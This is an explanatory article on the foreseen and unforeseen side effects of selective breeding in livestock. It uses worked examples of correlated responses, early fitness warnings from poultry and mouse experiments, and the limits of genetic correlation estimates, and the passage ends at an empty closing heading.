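# Foreseen and unforeseen side effects of selective breeding in livestock

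## What could breeders work out in advance about side effects?

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which animals become parents so that their offspring better suit human purposes. Farmers have done it since they first domesticated livestock roughly 12,000 years ago, and for nearly all of that time they judged animals by eye and rule of thumb. In the first half of the twentieth century, geneticists made breeding a branch of applied statistics, and the animals then changed fast. Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, reached a given weight about one day sooner each year.

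In *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) drew on more than 100 references to catalogue problems that accompanied production gains in broilers, pigs and dairy cows, from defective eggs and leg disorders to weaker immune responses. Breeders could have calculated some of these problems in advance. Since the 1940s, they have had a theory, with a core that fits on one line of algebra, for predicting how selection for one trait will change another.

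### Selecting on a measured trait

Cows in a herd differ in milk yield partly because of their genes and partly because of feed, age, illness and luck. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is due to inherited additive gene effects. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, writes it as h² = VA/VP, the additive genetic variance divided by the total observed variance. Additive effects sum gene by gene, so they pass from parent to offspring more dependably than effects that depend on a particular combination of genes, which every mating reshuffles. The sum of an animal's additive effects is its breeding value, or its worth as a parent.

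Bell (1977), in *Heritability in retrospect*, traced the word "heritability" to an 1832 magazine remark about public offices that passed down in families. He credited the modern technical sense to a 1936 bulletin by Jay Lush, who taught animal breeding at Iowa State. Lush told Bell in a letter that he had probably avoided using a single word until then because he feared readers would oversimplify the idea, as many later did. A trait with a heritability of 0.05 may still have a fair amount of genetic variation if differences in feed, housing and management cause much more variation, but such a low figure is easily misread as meaning that genes hardly matter.

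Heritability lets a breeder predict the offspring's performance from that of the parents. The breeder's equation, in Hill's form, is response = h² × selection differential, where h² is the heritability and the differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If the parents beat the herd by 1,000 kg of milk and the heritability is 0.30, their daughters should average about 300 kg more than the herd did. Breeders usually express the differential in standard deviations (a measure of how widely a trait spreads around its mean) and call it the selection intensity, i. Keeping the best 38 animals in every 100 gives an intensity of about 1.

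According to *Jay Lush*, a former student's memoir in Lohmann Information, the 1945 edition of Lush's textbook shows how to calculate the expected gain in fleece weight from selection. So by the end of the Second World War, anyone with decent production records could forecast the gain in the trait they were selecting for.

### The correlation farmers see and the one they breed on

Side effects enter through the genetic correlation: how closely the inherited parts of two traits vary together, from −1 to +1. Farmers cannot see it. What they see is the phenotypic correlation, the association between the two sets of records (do the heavy milkers take longer to get back in calf?), and that mixes inheritance with circumstance. Rauw and colleagues give the recipe for the mixture:

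rp = h1 × h2 × rg + e1 × e2 × re

Here rp, rg and re are the phenotypic, genetic and environmental correlations, h1 and h2 are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and each e is the square root of 1 − h².

The visible correlation can be badly misleading. If milk yield has a heritability of 0.30, the days from calving to conception ("days open") have a heritability of 0.05, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.4, then genes for more milk also tend to delay conception. This genetic link adds only about 0.05 to the visible correlation. The environmental correlation has a weight of 0.82, because most of the variation in both traits is environmental, so an environmental correlation of only −0.06 would cancel the genetic contribution. That could happen if well-fed, healthy cows gave a little more milk and also conceived a little sooner. The farm's records would then show no link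 between milk and fertility. With an environmental correlation of −0.2, the best milkers would look slightly *more* fertile than the rest.

The genetic antagonism is 0.4 throughout. A farmer could be right that his best cows breed well and still be breeding a less fertile herd. The gap between the phenotypic and genetic correlations appears in real data as well as in these made-up numbers. *Strain-specific genetic relationships between Mycoplasma synoviae immunity and egg production traits*, a 2026 study of laying hens, reports phenotypic correlations below the genetic ones for every pair of traits it examined.

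Genetic correlations have two sources, pleiotropy and linkage. Pleiotropy occurs when one gene affects two or more traits. In linkage, the traits are affected by separate genes that lie close together on a chromosome and so tend to be inherited together. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) explains that pleiotropy can arise because a gene's product acts on several targets or belongs to a metabolic pathway with several downstream effects.

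The difference between linked genes and a single gene that affects both traits (a pleiotropic gene) matters to a breeder who wants to remove the correlation. Recombination, the exchange of chromosome segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, can separate linked genes and weaken their correlation over generations, but it cannot split a single gene. Chebib and Guillaume simulated 120 pairs of linked genes and 120 pleiotropic genes. They found that, unless mutation rates were high, the linked pairs maintained a lower correlation even without recombination within pairs. One mutation in a pleiotropic gene changes both traits, whereas a linked pair needs a mutation in each gene.

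Rauw and colleagues expect pleiotropy to be common in farm animals, because production traits depend on many metabolic processes and a gene that alters one of these is likely to affect more than one trait. The measured correlation between two traits is the net effect of all such genes. A correlation of 0.4 is well short of 1, so some bulls could be good for both milk and fertility, but breeders would have to look for them.

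### From correlation to forecast

A correlated response is the change in a trait nobody selected for, caused by selection on a genetically correlated trait. The formula is

CR = i × h1 × h2 × rg × σp2

with these symbols:

- CR is the correlated response in trait 2, per generation
- i is the intensity of selection on trait 1
- h1 and h2 are the square roots of the heritabilities of trait 1 and trait 2
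- rg is the genetic correlation between them
- σp2 is the phenotypic standard deviation of trait 2, in that trait's own units

The square roots appear in the formula because h, the square root of the heritability, is also the correlation between an animal's own record and its breeding value, as van der Werf (2005) shows in *Genetic change of multiple traits*. Selecting on milk records with intensity i therefore improves the breeding value for milk by i × h1 genetic standard deviations. The second trait changes by rg times that number of its own genetic standard deviations. One genetic standard deviation of the second trait equals h2 × σp2, so multiplying these terms gives the formula.

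For the dairy example, set the intensity at 1 and the standard deviation of days open at 60 days. That spread is realistic: *Integrating Genomic Selection and a Genome-Wide Association Study to Improve Days Open*, a study of Thai dairy cattle, cites 64 days for Holsteins in Iran and 68 in Japan. Then

CR = 1 × 0.548 × 0.224 × 0.4 × 60 ≈ 2.9 days.

The predicted change is about 3 days per generation, or about 30 days over ten generations if the genetic correlation and the other inputs hold for that long. Lush thought breeders could forecast the near future rather well but could not estimate where the limits lay.

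Evangelista, Valloto and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Insights*, studied first-lactation Holsteins in southern Brazil. They estimated heritabilities of 0.31 for the overall level of milk yield and 0.07 for days open, with a genetic correlation of 0.22 between the two. Days open had a standard deviation of 80 days. With these more recent data, the formula gives a similar result to the earlier one, 2.6 days per generation at the same selection intensity.

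One way to judge whether 3 days is a lot is to ask how much selection it would take to undo. Falconer compared correlated and direct responses in *The American Naturalist* in 1952, while studying whether to select animals in the environment where their descendants will live. When selection is equally intense, the ratio of the correlated response to the direct one is rg × h1/h2, which is 0.98 in the dairy example. Selecting cows for milk therefore lengthens days open almost exactly as fast as selecting them only on their own fertility records would shorten it. Reversing the effect of one generation of selection for milk on days open would take about one generation of selection for fertility alone.

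But a farmer watching the herd would not notice the change. If a generation takes five years, the drift is 0.6 days a year, in a trait where individual cows routinely differ by months. In a herd of 100 cows, the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of about 8.5 days from chance alone, fourteen times the drift. To detect the drift by comparing one year with the next, at the usual threshold of two standard errors, a breeder would need records on about 80,000 cows in each year. The weather, the feed and the skill at spotting cows in heat would also have to be the same in both years.

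Milk improves by 0.30 of a standard deviation per generation, while days open changes by only 0.05, and the farmer has a direct financial reason to watch milk. After fifty years, the lost month would be obvious from old records. But the herd's housing and diet would also have changed by then, so the farmer would have good reasons to blame something other than the bulls.

### Selecting for several traits, and the record nobody kept

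Breeders usually want to improve more than one trait. A breeding goal is the list of those traits, with the weight given to each. A selection index combines several measured traits into a single score, which breeders use to rank candidates for parenthood. The goal concerns breeding values, which nobody can observe, so the index is the best available estimate of them from records. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, date the method to a 1936 paper by Smith on plant selection.

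Lanoy Hazel and Lush, both of Iowa State, applied the index to livestock in 1942. They found that it gave a larger response than either improving one trait at a time over successive generations or setting a separate minimum standard for each trait. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, gave the index its name and listed what a breeder must know to build one: the relative economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the phenotypic and genetic correlations between every pair of traits. That amounts to eight numbers for two traits and 120 for ten.

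This list is demanding, and Hill remarks that the literature is still full of poor estimates. But Hazel's constants include every quantity in the correlated-response formula except the selection intensity, which breeders set themselves. From 1943 onwards, a breeder who built an index properly could forecast side effects among all the traits in it. A way to prevent them came later, when Kempthorne and Nordskog proposed the restricted index. *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* explains that this index controls the genetic change in chosen traits while others improve.

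Breeders can forecast side effects only on traits that someone has recorded. To predict a change in fertility, they need fertility records from a great many related animals, because geneticists estimate a genetic correlation by checking whether the relatives of animals that do well on one trait do well or badly on the other. Even with days-open records on 27,031 cows, Evangelista and colleagues got a 95 percent interval of 0.11 to 0.32 for the correlation with milk yield, which in the formula means an increase of 1.3 to 3.8 days per generation. Without fertility records, they could not have estimated the correlation at all, but selection for milk would still have lengthened days open.

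Breeders left such traits out for ordinary reasons. Growth is cheap to record with a weighing scale and fairly heritable, so selecting for it produces results quickly. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, argue that breeding programmes relied on easily recorded traits and so neglected those that are difficult or costly to record, including health and welfare. Rauw and colleagues conclude that people must describe unwanted responses before they can anticipate them.

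Breeders can forecast a harm before it happens, because the theory relies on variation between families today, and a herd whose average fertility is still excellent has plenty of that. The theory fails for a disease that no animal in the population has yet developed, because there are no cases to record and so no correlation to estimate. Anyone who foresaw such a disease would have had to reason from physiology.

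### Four verdicts

What people could have known about a particular harm therefore depends on what was in print, and when. Three tests settle most cases. To pass the date test, a warning must have appeared before the harm became common. To pass the specificity test, it must have named the trait, the direction of change and the kind of animal; "selection for production will weaken the stock" is too vague because it fits almost any later trouble. The third test is whether breeders, or the people who advised them, could have read the warning, which is true of a textbook or journal paper but not of a private letter. The tests yield four verdicts.

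| Verdict | Date | Specificity | What breeders could read or see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | A publication predates the spread of the harm | It specifies this harm | The warning itself |
| Derivable but not named | The theory or the facts predate the spread of the harm | They lead to this harm, but no known publication specified it | The ingredients, without the warning |
| Known and accepted | The harm was visible while selection went on | Breeders could identify the harm and tolerated it for the gain | The harm, in their own animals |
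| Surprise | No theory or fact that pointed to the harm predates it | Nothing available at the time led to this harm | Nothing that would have helped |

The verdict "derivable but not named" is the most open to abuse, because almost any harm looks derivable afterwards. It applies only if the harm follows from estimates or mechanisms that were already in print, so that a competent reader at the time could have worked it out. The verdict is also provisional, since the discovery of one forgotten paper that predicted the harm would change it to "named in advance". The same tests of date and specificity apply to warnings that never came true, which count as false alarms only if they were definite enough to be wrong.

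A harm can belong to more than one category over time if somebody predicts it and breeders later see it and carry on. Breeders can recognize other harms from the start without any theory. Rauw and colleagues describe turkeys in which selection for muscle made the males so heavy that they damaged the hens' backs in mating. Breeders turned to artificial insemination for the whole flock and kept selecting for weight, so the harm to natural mating counts as "known and accepted".

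## Who warned early that selection for production would cost animals their fitness?

From about 1950, some geneticists warned that strong selection for almost any trait would reduce animals' fitness, their ability to survive and leave offspring. Their argument was general and, unlike the correlated-response formula, needed no records of the trait at risk. They were mostly right about the direction of change, but they seldom specified which part of fitness would decline, in which animals, or how soon.

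### Why a population resists selection

In 1950, Michael Lerner, a poultry geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the name "genetic homeostasis" for the tendency of a well-adapted population to resist changes in its genetic composition. He published a book on it in 1954. Over many generations, natural selection has removed the variants that leave the fewest offspring, so the typical animal is already close to the best available compromise. A breeder picks parents that are far from typical in one trait. If those parents are slightly less fertile, or their young slightly less likely to survive, they leave fewer offspring than the breeder intended, and the next generation changes less than the breeder's equation predicts. Progress should therefore slow while plenty of genetic variation remains. If the breeder stops selecting, the population should revert toward its earlier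 state.

Breeders had reason to listen to Lerner. Allard writes in *Israel Michael Lerner* that commercial poultry producers credited Lerner's selection indexes with substantially increasing egg production, and that his 1950 textbook helped turn animal breeding from an art into a science.

The clearest early example came from fruit flies. *Attenuation of Genetic Progress Under Continued Selection in Poultry* (Lerner and Dempster, 1951) describes an experiment in which Mather and Harrison crossed two strains of fly and selected for a high number of bristles on the abdomen. The count rose fairly steadily for 20 generations, while fertility fell so far that the line nearly died out. When Mather and Harrison stopped selecting and let the flies breed freely, the bristle count fell back to near its starting level within five generations and stayed there for more than 100 generations.

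They also began selecting again, at generation 24, from the flies whose bristle count had fallen back. This time the count rose without any loss of fertility, and it did not fall when selection stopped ten generations later. Mather and Harrison attributed the difference to linkage. The first round of selection had carried along harmful genes that sat beside the bristle genes, and recombination had since separated some of them. The loss of fertility was severe but, for this trait, avoidable, so a breeder could have read the experiment as a warning or as a reason to be patient.

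### The long-shanked Leghorns

Lerner and Dempster wanted to know whether the same thing happened in chickens. Lerner had bred a line of White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed, for long shanks (the shank is the lower part of the leg). The line came from the university's laying flock, which served as the control. For about seven generations, the difference in shank length between the selected hens and the control grew by 0.19 cm a year, reaching 1.36 cm in 1945. Progress then stopped, and in 1949 the difference was 1.25 cm.

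The line still had genetic variation. The estimated genetic variance averaged 0.059 in the early years and 0.062 in the later ones, and heritability had not fallen. But reproduction had declined, from an average of 3.75 measured offspring per dam to 2.47.

That drop alone proves little, because the line was small, with 15 to 33 new dams a year, and was heavily inbred by 1949. Such inbreeding is enough to make eggs hatch badly, whatever the length of the hens' shanks. Lerner and Dempster therefore asked whether, among the hens chosen as dams, those with the longest shanks left fewer offspring than the rest.

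Suppose a breeder chooses two hens whose shanks exceed the flock average by 0.2 cm and 0.6 cm. The intended selection differential is 0.4 cm. If the first hen leaves six daughters and the second leaves two, the average weighted by daughters is 0.3 cm, or 75 percent of the selection intended. In the flock Lerner and Dempster studied, this figure was 94 percent while the line was gaining shank length and 77 percent in the later period. About half of the later loss occurred at hatching, and the rest came from lower egg numbers and poorer chick survival. When they used family averages, which are a better guide to a hen's genes than her own shanks, the figure fell from 98 to 68 percent. They found no such loss on the fathers' side.

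The yearly figures vary widely, from 102 percent in 1945 to 48 percent in 1946, as expected with so few dams. Even if they are accurate, they do not explain the whole plateau. Lerner and Dempster calculated that the extra loss through the dams could have cancelled nearly half of the early rate of gain. They thought that deaths of long-shanked embryos and chicks within families would account for less than another fifth, and suspected that non-additive gene effects accounted for the rest. Natural selection opposed the breeder's selection, but was probably too weak to stop the line's progress on its own.

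Their second experiment had a different result. The laying flock had been selected for egg number since the early 1930s. Pullets hatched in 1933 averaged 126 eggs, and those hatched in 1948 averaged 225. The yearly gain had fallen from 6 eggs in the first decade to about 3 in the last, yet the best layers left slightly more daughters than the breeders had planned for, so natural selection was not opposing egg number.

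Lerner and Dempster reasoned that selection for eggs was partly selection for fitness, because egg number is itself part of reproduction and their measure counted every pullet housed, so a hen that died early scored badly. On general grounds, they still expected selection for egg number to damage some part of fitness that the measure left out, such as the share of fertile eggs that hatch. Their warning was more specific than most later ones because it named a trait, a direction of change and a kind of animal.

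### A second claim under the same name

Lerner's 1954 book contained another idea, which is easy to confuse with the first. He argued that heterozygosity, or carrying two different versions of a gene, itself keeps development stable, so that animals with many mixed gene pairs grow and reproduce normally across a wider range of conditions. The American Philosophical Society's *A Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS* summarises the argument as being that a population benefits from staying genetically varied even when its members look alike.

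The two claims call for different precautions. If extreme animals leave fewer young, a breeder should record fertility and survival and select for them too. If the trouble is lost heterozygosity, the breeder should avoid inbreeding and cross separate lines, and may then be able to keep selecting for production. John Thoday, who worked on fruit flies, challenged the second claim in 1958. He argued that stability came from sets of genes that selection had fitted to work together, not from heterozygosity itself. The second half of the bristle experiment fits that view fairly well, since the flies stayed fertile at a high bristle count once recombination had produced new gene combinations.

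Allard quotes a generally unfriendly critic who called the book "speculative, imaginative, controversial, and influential". The argument over heterozygosity did not disprove the first claim, and the shank experiment does not depend on that argument.

### Slippage, plateaus and a wrong forecast about turkeys

In 1955 Gordon Dickerson, another poultry geneticist, gave the name "genetic slippage" to the gap between the progress breeders expected and the progress they got. He was concerned with selection for several objectives at once, where part of the gain in one trait offsets losses in another, and where continued selection can itself turn the genetic correlations between the objectives negative. He was warning breeders about wasted effort more than about sick animals. His warning concerned traits they were already selecting for, so it gave them little idea of what might be happening to the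 others.

Abplanalp (1962), in *Modification of selection limits for egg number*, cited several reports, including Dickerson's, of flocks in which selection for egg number had stopped or practically stopped working. Poultry breeders held a meeting on the subject in the early 1970s.

At a meeting in France in September 1971, Clayton told the audience directly to worry about fitness. *Selection Plateaux in Poultry* (Clayton, 1972) reviewed long selection experiments in mice, flour beetles, a fungus and fruit flies. Fitness had fallen markedly in the beetles, fungus and flies, and in many cases the response to selection had stopped. Every closed mouse population selected for body size had eventually reached a plateau. When unrelated plateaued lines were crossed, the mice grew larger again, but their fitness fell and one of the lines died out. Clayton wrote that poultry breeders should take note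 of these results.

Clayton then turned to turkeys. Commercial breeders were already reporting that the most extreme lines for weight and shape were difficult to reproduce, and Clayton thought it likely that their "greatly reduced fitness will inhibit much further progress in body size". That forecast was wrong. The average slaughter weight of American turkeys rose from 8.9 kg in 1970 to 11.6 kg in 1995, according to the 1998 review by Rauw and colleagues.

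Clayton had counted on natural selection to hold back gains in production, but artificial insemination stopped it from doing so. Groen Kennisnet's *13.4 Selection limits*, a teaching text on animal breeding, notes more generally that a better environment can sometimes remove a limit set by natural selection. This makes genetic homeostasis less useful as a warning. Lerner's theory predicts that unfit animals will hold the breeder back, but that depends on their leaving fewer offspring. If the farm provides insemination, incubators and medicine, they may leave as many as the breeder wants, in which case production and the damage both keep rising.

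Clayton was also pessimistic about egg production. He put the century's total gain at roughly 50 eggs per hen and saw almost no recent improvement. Dickerson had already disputed that view, and later estimates did show genetic progress in commercial flocks. Breeders who had heard geneticists announce a limit and then saw their stock exceed it had some excuse for discounting the warning about fitness.

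### Fat mice and difficult calvings

Two abstracts printed side by side around 1978 gave much more definite warnings. In the first, R. C. Roberts of the Institute of Animal Genetics in Edinburgh considered why mice selected for body weight reproduce poorly. Selection for early growth favours mice with large appetites. The extra food goes into lean tissue while they are young, but their appetite does not shrink to match when lean growth slows, so they become fat. Roberts thought this fatness was the main reason large mice, particularly females, reproduce poorly. He gave increasing homozygosity (having two identical copies of more genes) as a possible further cause.

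Roberts thought that separating the good and bad effects genetically would be difficult and inefficient. He advised continuing to select for weight gain while restricting the animals' food. Broiler companies did much the same. Rauw and colleagues describe routine husbandry practices to limit the adult weight of breeding birds. Farmers can manage a side effect this way, but it remains in the stock, and managing it becomes more necessary with each further generation of selection.

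The second abstract, written in French by F. Ménissier, a geneticist at the Jouy-en-Josas research centre near Paris, concerned beef cattle. Ménissier identified difficult calvings as a direct consequence of selection for muscle growth. He also listed the loss of local breeds and the spread of major genes that had harmful side effects, with double muscling as the chief example. He described the cattle industry as increasing the potential for muscle growth while treating the consequences with some success. If the industry was not careful, he warned, the antagonism could grow until it became irreversible for the species.

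Ménissier named the animal, the trait and the direction of change. But anyone who kept heavily muscled cattle could already see the hard calvings, so the harm is better classed as "known and accepted" than "named in advance". The forecast was in the word "irreversible", and the abstract gave no date or measure for it.

### A limited budget

Unlike the arguments above, resource allocation theory offered a general reason why production should conflict with health and fertility in particular. According to this theory, an animal has limited energy and nutrients, so what selection adds to one function is taken from others. Rauw and colleagues trace the theory's development from 1963, when Rendel suggested that genetic correlations could arise because two traits draw on the same resources. When the supply increases, both traits can grow and the correlation is positive, but when it is tight they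 compete and the correlation is negative. Goddard and Beilharz made this into a theory of fitness in 1977, and Beilharz and colleagues developed it further in 1993.

The core of the theory is that the components of fitness multiply, while the resources they require add. A sow's lifetime output, for example, is her number of litters times her average litter size. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she has ten units of resources and needs one for each litter and one for each piglet in the average litter. Five litters of five give 25 piglets, the maximum. If breeders raise litter size to eight by selection, she has resources for only two litters and her total falls to 16. Natural selection would therefore favour an intermediate litter size. But with 13 units she could have five litters of eight, or 40 piglets, and selection for larger litters would seem to have done no harm.

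Under this theory, the harm depends on the environment. Groen Kennisnet reports an experiment that fits, in which quail selected for weight at four weeks of age reached a limit at about generation 25, and the limit disappeared when the birds got a better diet. Beilharz and colleagues supposed that domestication at first gave animals a surplus, because they no longer had to search for food or fight off predators, and that selection for production had since used it up in many situations.

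The theory has a large advantage over the correlated-response formula because it predicts the sign of the correlation without any measurement. If an animal's resources are short, a function that uses many of them and that breeders ignore will tend to decline. But hardly anyone has measured those resources, so the theory can explain a fall in fertility by a shortage and stable fertility by a sufficient supply. Luiting and colleagues suggested using residual feed intake, the feed an animal eats beyond what its maintenance and production account for, as a measure of the resources left for movement, coping with stress and fighting infection. That would make the theory easier to test, but in 1998 Rauw and colleagues were still calling for research into the quantities involved.

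Big animals can reproduce poorly because they eat too much as well as because they are short of resources. Roberts's mice bred badly from overeating, and his remedy was to feed them less, whereas a sow short of resources needs more food. A breeder who knew only that big animals reproduce poorly would have to look at the physiology to know which remedy to use.

### The forecasts of 1998

Many of the harms that Rauw and colleagues catalogued in their review were already well established when they published it. They argued that selection has led high-producing animals to put a disproportionate share of their resources into production, leaving too little in reserve to respond adequately to infection or other stress. Data from turkeys give this explanation some support. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, 11.8 percent of birds from a line selected for weight at 16 weeks died,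 compared with 1.6 percent of an unselected control strain. The data from dairy cattle do not fit a shortage that affects every function equally. Genetic correlations in the review link higher milk yield to more mastitis, ketosis (a metabolic disorder of early lactation) and leg trouble, but to slightly fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs.

The review predicted that side effects would become more frequent and more serious if breeders went on selecting for production efficiency alone. DNA technology and new reproductive techniques would speed up both the gains and the harms. Broilers showed what could happen to other species, because breeders had selected them almost entirely for weight at a given age, with high intensity and short generations. Pigs and cattle had been through fewer generations of milder selection for more traits. Even selection for feed efficiency could cause harm,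 since animals may need some of the feed it saves to cope with stress.

The most useful forecast came from Rauw and colleagues, who expected animals to divert resources first from traits outside the breeding goal. Lerner and Dempster had reasoned similarly in 1951, when they examined hatchability for hidden side effects of selecting for egg production. The forecast is not about any particular trait, so by itself it fails the specificity test. But a breeder could apply it using only the breeding goal, by listing what an animal needs to survive and reproduce, crossing off whatever the goal includes, and starting to keep records on the rest. For a dairy programme that selected only on milk, fertility would have been near the top of the list, and the Swedish geneticist Jan Philipsson had already warned about it specifically.

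In the review, Rauw and colleagues recommended a broader breeding goal of animals that stay productive for a long time without signs of disturbed welfare, which would require breeders to accept slower gains. They estimated that the genetic trend in commercial animals may take five to ten years to really change after a breeding programme changes course, so breeders would have to start early.

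## How far ahead can a measured genetic correlation be trusted?

The forecast of about three extra days open per generation in the dairy herd depended on a genetic correlation of 0.4. An estimate of this correlation may be poor, and even a good one describes only one population at one time. Selection and the way farmers feed their animals can both change the true value afterwards. In one of the most direct tests, with mice, the theory's predictions held for four generations and then failed.

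### The error in the estimate

Formulas for the likely error in a genetic correlation came more than a decade after Hazel's 1943 paper. According to Parker (1966), in *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations*, Reeve published one for parents and offspring in 1955, and Robertson and Tallis published others for groups of relatives in 1959. The usual approximation is

SE(rg) = (1 − rg²)/√2 × √[SE(h1²) × SE(h2²) / (h1² × h2²)]

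where SE is the standard error. What matters is how large each heritability's error is compared with the heritability itself.

Suppose geneticists estimate the heritability of milk yield at 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and that of days open at 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02. If the true genetic correlation between the two traits is 0.4, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.15. A 95 percent interval around 0.4 then runs from 0.10 to 0.70, which corresponds to between 0.7 and 5.2 extra days open per generation of selection for milk. With fewer records, the standard errors of the heritabilities might be 0.10 and 0.05. The standard error of the correlation would then be 0.34, and the breeder could not tell the correlation from zero or know whether selection for milk would harm fertility, help it or have no effect.

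Fertility and survival have low heritabilities, so even a small error is a large fraction of the estimate. Forecasts from genetic correlations are therefore least reliable for the traits breeders most need to protect. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many animals. In Parker's simulations of populations with 48 parents per generation, the estimated correlations varied widely around the true ones.

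Large commercial data sets have greatly reduced the sampling error in genetic correlations between traits that breeders record. Misztal and Gowane (2025), in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity in large genomic models*, give an example with 1,600 animals, two traits with heritabilities of 0.25 and moderately accurate breeding values, where the standard error of the correlation is below 0.10. Some pig and broiler companies have DNA data on more than 200,000 animals per line.

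### Selection uses up the best genes first

A correlation can also change because selection makes some alleles (versions of a gene) more common. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, divided genes into four types according to their effects on two traits. The table applies their scheme to a made-up population in which a breeder selects equally for growth and fertility. Fertility is scored so that more is better, which makes a harmful correlation negative. (Days open runs the other way, so the harmful correlation in the dairy example was positive.)

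| Type of gene | Effect on growth | Effect on fertility | Allele frequency, before → after | Contribution to genetic covariance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | +1 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0 → 0 |
| Fertility only | 0 | +1 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0 → 0 |
| Good for both | +1 | +1 | 0.50 → 0.90 | +0.50 → +0.18 |
| Antagonistic | +1 | −1 | 0.50 → 0.50 | −0.50 → −0.50 |
| All genes | | | | 0 → −0.32 |

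The genetic correlation is the genetic covariance divided by the product of the two traits' genetic standard deviations. Each gene contributes 2q(1 − q) times the product of its effects on the two traits to the covariance, where q is the allele's frequency. That contribution is largest when q is 0.5 and disappears once every animal carries only the same allele.

An allele that improves both traits gives its carriers two units of merit, so it spreads fastest. The antagonistic allele adds one unit through one trait and subtracts one through the other, so selection does not change its frequency. By the time the allele that improves both traits has reached a frequency of 0.90, the genetic correlation has fallen from zero to −0.30. If selection continued until only the antagonistic gene still varied, the correlation would be −1.

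In 1950, breeders could read in Lerner's textbook about Hazel's argument that selection for two traits would first fix the genes that help both. Bohren and colleagues mention some support from a 1962 chicken experiment, but also an exception. If the alleles that are good for both traits are rare at first, their contribution grows as they approach a frequency of 0.5, and the correlation may improve for a while. In 1974, Sheridan and Barker noted in *Two-trait Selection and the Genetic Correlation* that people generally expected the correlation to become more negative but still had little experimental evidence for it.

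Selection can also change a genetic correlation within one generation, before allele frequencies have changed much. When breeders select for both growth and fertility, an animal with mediocre genes for one trait becomes a parent only if its genes for the other are good. Among the chosen parents, good genes for one trait therefore tend to accompany mediocre genes for the other. Recombination removes about half of this association between unlinked genes each generation, but further selection renews it. Hidalgo Moreno (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Parameters and Accuracy of Genomic Selection*, cites a theoretical result by Itoh that selection on several traits always moves their correlation in the undesirable direction.

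Adding fertility to the breeding goal protects it, but makes it harder to keep improving both fertility and the trait selected alongside it. In an example that Hidalgo Moreno takes from Cheverud, two traits with a correlation of −0.80 improve together at one-fifth the rate of two uncorrelated traits.

Selection for growth alone does not have the same bias, because it favours an allele that raises growth but harms the other trait as strongly as one that improves both. In Parker's simulations of selection on one trait, the correlation stayed near its starting value when half or more of the offspring became parents, and fell when only a fifth did. When gene effects were additive, the response of the unselected trait agreed closely with theory.

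### Experiments that disagreed with the formula

Clayton and three colleagues tested the correlated-response formula in fruit flies in 1957. They selected for the number of bristles on the abdomen and counted those on the side of the thorax. If the formula is right, selection for fewer abdominal bristles should lower the thorax count as much as selection for more raises it. Selection for more generally did raise the thorax count, but selection for fewer left it unchanged.

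The results were erratic, and Clayton's group suspected that chance changes in gene frequency were important because the correlation was low. Bohren and colleagues suggested instead that alleles that raised both counts may have been rare at the start, so they could become much more common but not much rarer.

The formula also implies that selecting for trait 1 should change trait 2 as much as selecting for trait 2 changes trait 1, if both responses are measured in standard deviations and selection is equally intense. Bohren and colleagues used a computer to follow both kinds of selection for nine generations. In one run, all the genes had equal effects and a frequency of 0.5, except that the antagonistic allele, which raised trait 1 and lowered trait 2, started at 0.2. The genetic correlation started at about 0.14. If nothing had changed, selection for trait 1 would have raised trait 2 by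 nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation. Instead, trait 2 fell by 0.39, while selection for trait 2 raised trait 1 by 0.38.

Selection for trait 1 had made the antagonistic allele more common, until its effect outweighed that of the gene that was good for both traits, while selection for trait 2 had made it rarer. This change happens too fast in the model because the model has only one gene of each type. By the paper's formula, the early asymmetry would be only 1 to 10 percent as large with 100 genes of each type.

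Bohren and colleagues concluded that forecasts of correlated responses go out of date much sooner than forecasts of direct responses. A trait's genetic variance is the sum of positive contributions from many genes. The genetic covariance between two traits usually comes from fewer genes, or is a balance of positive and negative contributions, so a modest change in gene frequencies can alter it greatly. They advised re-estimating the parameters every generation. Sheldon (1963), in *Studies in Artificial Selection of Quantitative Characters*, had already re-estimated parameters at intervals during more than 30 generations of selection in fruit flies, but only for the selected trait, abdominal bristle number.

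Falconer reported the mouse test in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* (1960). He selected some mice for growth on ample feed and others for growth on poor feed. In each generation he reared some of their relatives on the other diet, so he could treat growth on the two diets as two traits. From the responses to selection, he calculated the genetic correlation that would explain them, known as the realised genetic correlation, in two ways that should agree. The two estimates were 0.67 and 0.65 over the first four generations, but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations 5 to 13. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the theory with constant parameters no longer fitted. Falconer attributed the change to selection.

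Other tests found closer agreement between estimated and realised correlations. Bohren and colleagues report that Reeve and Robertson found good agreement when they selected fruit flies for wing or thorax length. Siegel selected chickens for body weight or breast angle over four generations and got realised correlations of about 0.55 and 0.45.

Selection tends to lower fitness faster than it raises it. Frankham (1990), in *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical?*, collected 30 studies, mostly of insects, rodents and poultry, in which researchers had selected a fitness trait in both directions. In 24 of them, the response was greater towards lower fitness. The mean realised heritability was 0.259 for downward selection and 0.173 for upward selection. Natural selection has already made most helpful alleles common, which leaves more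 room for decline than for improvement.

If the same holds for cows, the earlier estimate that one generation of selection for fertility would undo one generation of selection for milk is too optimistic. At Frankham's average rates, recovery would take about 1.5 times as long as the decline. This is only a rough guide, because these experiments selected directly for fitness.

The same asymmetry suggests that culling the worst reproducers is a cheap precaution. Gowe, a poultry geneticist, argued that inherited differences in reproduction matter mostly among the worst 10 to 20 percent of animals. He culled hens with low fertility or hatchability from lines selected for egg production, and apparently prevented the usual decline in reproduction. Frankham and two colleagues later compared selection with and without such culling and found that the culling worked.

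### How feed can reverse a correlation

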